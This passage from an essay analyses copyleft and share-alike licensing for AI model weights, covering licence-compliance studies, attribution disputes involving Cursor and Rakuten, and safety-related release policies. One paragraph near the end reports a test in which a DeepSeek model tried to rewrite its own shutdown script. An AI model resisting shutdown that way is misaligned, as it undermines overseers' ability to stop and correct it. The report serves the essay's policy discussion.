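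Duan gave way on distillation, and the permissive licences submitted in *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0) AND ModelGo Attribution License (MG-BY-2.0)* (Duan, 2025) expressly exclude models distilled from outputs. Duan also decided to withdraw the share-alike licence, because it no longer filled a clear gap without covering distillation. In August, Smith (2026) confirmed in the same review, on behalf of the OSI's licensing committee, that only the two permissive licences were on the agenda for the board's September meeting.

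Programmers have a similar problem, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does. Hatta describes how the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and replaced its copyleft licence with the MIT licence in March 2026. An analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that someone who had maintained the old code for a decade could hardly claim to have written an independent version. Hatta argues that copyleft always relied on rewriting being more expensive than complying, and that AI is removing this protection. A distillation clause would do more than restore it, because the GPL has never stopped anyone from writing a program that does the same thing as a GPL-licensed one.

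### What counts as a model's source

A copyleft licence for models also has to define what people must share. Someone adapting a model usually starts from the weights, which suggests that the weights are the preferred form for making modifications. But the original developer may need the training data and code to change what the model originally learned. The Fair AI licence includes models in its definition of source but excludes the datasets used to train them. Duan cited unresolved concerns about the preferred form as another reason for withdrawing ModelGo's share-alike licence.

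The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Free Software Foundation goes further and wants the training data itself to be free. If a share-alike licence treated that data as part of the source, most people who fine-tune a model couldn't lawfully publish the result, because they don't have the original model's training data and so couldn't comply.

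Hatta sees the link between source and object code as the core of copyleft, and thinks even full disclosure wouldn't recreate that link for models. A model's weights depend on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. Someone who has everything the developer published may still be unable to rebuild the same weights, or to check that the developer used what it published.

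Hatta instead proposes reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same declared inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical result. Developers would have to list every input, including the exact training data, and make the training process deterministic. Independent bodies would then rebuild models, or parts of the training run, and publish the results. For systems that improve themselves, Hatta would also require a signed log of every change and, ideally, proof that each new version remains reproducible, though no existing design is known to achieve this.

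Some evidence suggests that the basic idea is feasible. Researchers have reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from an 8-billion-parameter language model in 1,000 repeated runs, with a throughput overhead of about 62%, which another team later cut to about 34%. But running a model is much easier to control than training one, and Hatta accepts that full reproducibility isn't a realistic demand for trillion-parameter models at 2026 prices.

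Reproducibility also serves a different purpose from copyleft. It would let outsiders check a developer's account of how a model was made, but it doesn't oblige anyone to share anything. Hatta suggests requiring it for AI systems in government procurement and safety-critical medicine, which would depend on regulation more than licensing. It is stricter than many users need, since people routinely fine-tune open-weight models they could never rebuild.

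A more modest proposal, inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, deals with models inside copyleft software. The program's copyright holders would attach a note explaining how they read their existing licence. On this reading, a model that the program needs to work as intended is part of the program. Distributors must therefore supply its weights, architecture and training code, along with instructions for retraining it and putting it back into the program. If they can't lawfully share the training data, a detailed description is enough. Distributors who include someone else's pre-trained model must identify it and document any changes, but needn't obtain material they never had. Models that the program only calls through a public API are not covered by the licence.

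inno3 compares this to a note by the Linux kernel's developers, who declared that ordinary programs running on the kernel aren't derivative works of it, and to a similar one by Perl's creator about Perl scripts. Companies have relied on both for decades without a court ruling. But in those notes the copyright holders assured users that they owed less than they might have feared, and a court has good reason to hold an owner to such an assurance. With inno3's note, they would be asking distributors for more than many think the licence requires. inno3 accepts that a judge could disagree with the note, and the note itself gives way to the licence if the two conflict. Its main effect may be to discourage distributors from exploiting the licence's silence about models. The June 2026 text is still a draft, and Hermine, the licence-compliance tool on which inno3 plans to try it first, doesn't yet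 contain a model.

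## Compliance in practice and the governance of open-weight models

Few developers use copyleft for AI models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models published on Hugging Face by April 2025. About a million had no label. Of the 605,367 with a label, 62.8% were under permissive licences and 19.0% were under licences written for machine learning, many of which restrict use. Only 3,898 models, or 0.6%, were under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL. Another 0.6% were under weaker share-alike licences such as BY-SA.

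Jewitt and colleagues then traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and from those models to software on GitHub. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a share-alike model, while copyleft models led to copyleft software in 25.3% of cases. The researchers see the higher figure as a sign that some developers are committed to sharing, but programmers who already use the GPL may simply be more willing to build on a GPL model.

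These figures don't show what happens when someone fine-tunes a copyleft model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) comes closer by comparing licences in 320,065 pairs on Hugging Face, each consisting of a model and another derived from it. The licences differed in 15% of the pairs, or about 48,000. The researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits the direction of these changes, and 84% of the changes go from an earlier licence to a later one. Google's Gemma licence and most of Meta's Llama licences come early, MIT and Apache-2.0 in the middle, and GPL-3.0 and BY-SA near the end. Developers therefore tended to drop companies' restrictions, and they seem to have adopted copyleft more often than they abandoned it. However, the paper uses "copyleft" loosely, even for Creative Commons licences without a share-alike term,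 and it doesn't report how many models derived from a GPL model stayed under the GPL.

Most licences also require people to pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt's group looked for both in the files of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, another permissive licence. They counted the text as present if a scanning tool found at least 90% of it. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications in the same audit. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both.

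The researchers suspect that the design of the two sites explains much of the difference. GitHub users usually add a licence file, while Hugging Face users pick a label for the model's description page. The audit didn't cover copyleft licences, but missing licence text would be a bigger problem for them, because people who receive weights without the licence may never learn that they have a duty to share.

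### When a changed licence is a breach

Jewitt and colleagues classified 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and applications as violations, but this share depends heavily on their rules. It was 3.2% under the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% under those of an earlier academic study. Most of the difference comes from machine-learning licences, which the European tool doesn't cover. Jewitt and colleagues concluded that an application must include the terms of such a licence, and 84.9% of the violations they counted were applications that had replaced a machine-learning licence with a permissive one.

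Many of these may not be breaches, because most of the duties in model licences begin when someone distributes the model. The researchers found the applications by searching GitHub for Python files that name a model and contain code for loading it. This code usually downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs the program, so the programmer distributes software that uses the model but no copy of the weights.

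The 3.9% figure for share-alike datasets needs similar caution. Jewitt and colleagues counted 13,921 licence conflicts between datasets and models, and 37.4% of them were changes from share-alike to permissive terms. But if Szkalej and Senftleben are right, a model that hasn't memorised its training data contains nothing that BY-SA covers, and the training itself may not need a licence. The 3.9% figure is therefore good evidence that developers rarely treat share-alike terms on data as binding, but weaker evidence that they are breaking the law.

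Licence changes between a model and its fine-tune are stronger evidence about compliance, because someone who publishes a full fine-tune distributes a modified copy of the model. Gemma's terms require that person to pass on Google's agreement, yet Laufer and colleagues found that developers who changed this licence most often replaced it with Apache-2.0 or MIT. If Google's terms bind them, many of these developers are probably in breach. The study also counts permitted changes, such as releasing a fine-tune of an MIT model under the GPL while keeping the MIT notice.

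Missing licence text is similarly ambiguous. A developer that releases its own model without the text can't infringe its own rights, but people who redistribute the model are at risk because they are supposed to preserve a text they never received.

### Cursor and Rakuten

Two disputes in March 2026 show how people discover and settle such problems. Both were about attribution, and neither original licence seems to have required the company to share its improvements.

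Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic and reading the model's name in a request. Cursor then confirmed it. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

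Moonshot did not object. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and described an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also reports that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks. Moonshot's public licence for the earlier Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with one added clause, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Even if Kimi K2.5 had the same clause, Cursor may have been exempt under its separate agreement.

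A copyleft licence might not have changed the outcome. The GPL wouldn't have required Cursor to publish Composer 2 if it only offered the model as a service. The AGPL would have, but Moonshot could still have exempted Cursor in a private agreement, because an owner can license the same work to different people on different terms.

The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 under Apache-2.0 on 17 March. Its announcement credited "the best from the open source community" and its own data and engineering (Rakuten, 2026). Within hours, developers noticed that a configuration file identified the model as a DeepSeek model, according to Huxiu's article on the worldwide use of Chinese models, *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, so Rakuten was free to use Apache-2.0 if it kept the original notice. KOCPC, a small Taiwanese technology site, gives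 the most detailed account in *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). It reports that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's licence file and later added a notice crediting DeepSeek.

Rakuten voluntarily published its improved weights, which is the main thing a share-alike licence would have required. Cursor kept its improvements closed, which its licence apparently allowed.

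A similar case followed in September, when the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN presented its M3 model as "100% Saudi". Huxiu reports that commenters recognised its size and structure as those of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and that the person who had announced the HUMAIN model then confirmed the connection.

Public criticism led to an acknowledgement in all three cases, but an acknowledgement is very easy for a company to make. A share-alike licence might require the company to give up a closed product, and criticism alone is much less likely to make it do that.

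### Detection and enforcement

Software developers have won in court. *Permissive-Washing* cites *Jacobsen* and *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL. Both cases concerned ordinary programs. A developer who sued over copied weights would first have to persuade the court that copyright protects weights.

A licensor must also find the breach. The name in Cursor's traffic and the entry in Rakuten's configuration file were easy to read, but a company could have changed both to hide a model's origin. Voluntary disclosure doesn't help much, since only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face declare a base model, according to *Permissive-Washing*. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) describes tools for detecting licence violations as "severely lacking". It suggests model fingerprinting,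 which identifies a model by characteristic features, and watermarks in outputs. These might show where a model came from, but the licensor would still have to prove that someone had distributed it or offered it as a service, depending on the licence.

### Keeping improvements open

Supporters of copyleft want to stop companies from closing what a community has built. Open-weight models attract such communities. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models that began with one model from IBM's Granite series, and many of the other 146 came from independent developers. A binding copyleft licence would stop a company from taking the best of these, improving it and distributing the result as a closed product.

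A share-alike licence without a network clause like the AGPL's wouldn't stop a company from hosting a closed version, as Cursor did. Moonshot chose a different remedy when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Willison, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The company doesn't have to publish its improvements. TMTPost's *免费的代价*, an article on why Chinese developers have started charging abroad, describes their open licences generally as a way to collect payment. A share-alike term would give Moonshot other people's improvements but wouldn't pay for training the next model.

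Companies may also avoid copyleft models. The small number of such models doesn't prove this, since it reflects what developers offer, not what users would accept. Companies use the Linux kernel despite its GPL license because it is good and hard to replace, and a copyleft model that was clearly better than its rivals might succeed too. At present it would have to compete with strong models under MIT and Apache-2.0. Huxiu credits permissive terms and low costs for the popularity of Chinese models in national AI projects, including Singapore's SEA-LION and at least three of the five finalists in a South Korean programme. A developer whose main goal is adoption therefore has good reason to avoid a share-alike term.

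### Passing on safety terms

Supporters of use-restriction clauses hope that safety terms will also apply to downstream users, so that a ban on making malware, for example, covers people the original developer never meets. There is demand for such terms. McDuff and colleagues found them attached to 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face, and people used their online tool to generate 308 customised licences in about 14 months.

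The legal basis for use policies is weak. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright in weights apply here too, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* identifies several practical problems. Its survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 found a use policy for only 21.2%. Another 19.2% were Alibaba's Qwen models, which have a use policy that neither their descriptions nor their licences mention. American courts are sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link. A permissive licence such as Apache-2.0 also grants broad rights and leaves no room for further limits on use, so a separate policy may conflict with the licence on the same model.

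People also often drop the restrictions, as with the relabelled Gemma fine-tunes. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 0.4% of applications using a model with a machine-learning licence kept that type of licence. Many of the developers may have had no duty to keep it, for the reasons above, but dropping it can still leave users unaware that the model comes with restrictions.

The survey's researchers reply that governance need not depend on lawsuits. Hosting sites could remove models that people repeatedly misuse, and users could report violations. This seems the better case for use-restriction clauses, because a site can act on a clear rule without first proving who owns the weights. Removing a model would still have little effect on someone who has already downloaded it and intends to commit a crime with it.

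Free software advocates object to use restrictions themselves. Their definition of free software starts with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and McDuff and colleagues accept that use restrictions contradict it. Because the GPL rules out added restrictions, a developer can't use it both to keep models open and to pass on safety terms. A new licence could require both, but it would have the same enforcement problems.

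### Dangerous fine-tunes and limited release

Copyleft could also make AI less safe if it forced people to publish dangerous models. But if a security company fine-tunes a GPL model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the GPL lets the company use the model internally without publishing it.

If the company wants to give the model to a few trusted outsiders, such as hospitals testing their own networks, it would have to do so under the GPL, and any of them could then lawfully publish it. The company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to take away that right. The GPL's exception for contractors might cover an evaluator who works exclusively for the company, but not independent researchers or customers. Under an AGPL-style licence, even controlled access through a website would require the company to offer the modified model to the site's users. A permissive licence allows all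 of these limited releases.

Copyleft doesn't force anyone to publish a dangerous fine-tune, but it removes the options between keeping it private and letting it spread, such as a limited release. A limited release has little safety value for a fine-tune that translates legal documents, but it may be the only responsible way to share one that helps people attack computer systems.

### The dispute over releasing weights

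Developers are now deciding whether to release the weights of their most capable models. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy under which it will approve a model separately for its hosted service and for release as open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model people can already download and with leading closed models. DeepSeek still defends open weights as good for research, the economy and outside scrutiny, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy can restrict their release.

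In a test by the research organisation Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's safeguards active and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews. The two channels differ because someone running downloaded weights can leave out those safeguards, and a licence can't restore them.

Other countries still have reason to want downloadable models, because a government that holds the weights doesn't risk suddenly losing access to a model. Huxiu notes that American export controls left users of Anthropic's models only 90 minutes to switch to alternatives.

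Copyleft takes effect only after a model is released, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should release one. It also doesn't bind a developer that owns all the rights in its own model. But it could prevent a company from adopting a policy like DeepSeek's for models it builds on someone else's work. If the original model were under the AGPL, and the licence bound the company, the company couldn't host an improved version while withholding its weights on safety grounds.

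Shanklin and colleagues favour copyleft for models but want regulation alongside it. Article 53(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the duty to give documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Recital 102, which helps courts interpret the exemption, allows these licences to require people to keep the same or comparable terms when they distribute the model. A developer can therefore choose copyleft without losing the exemption.
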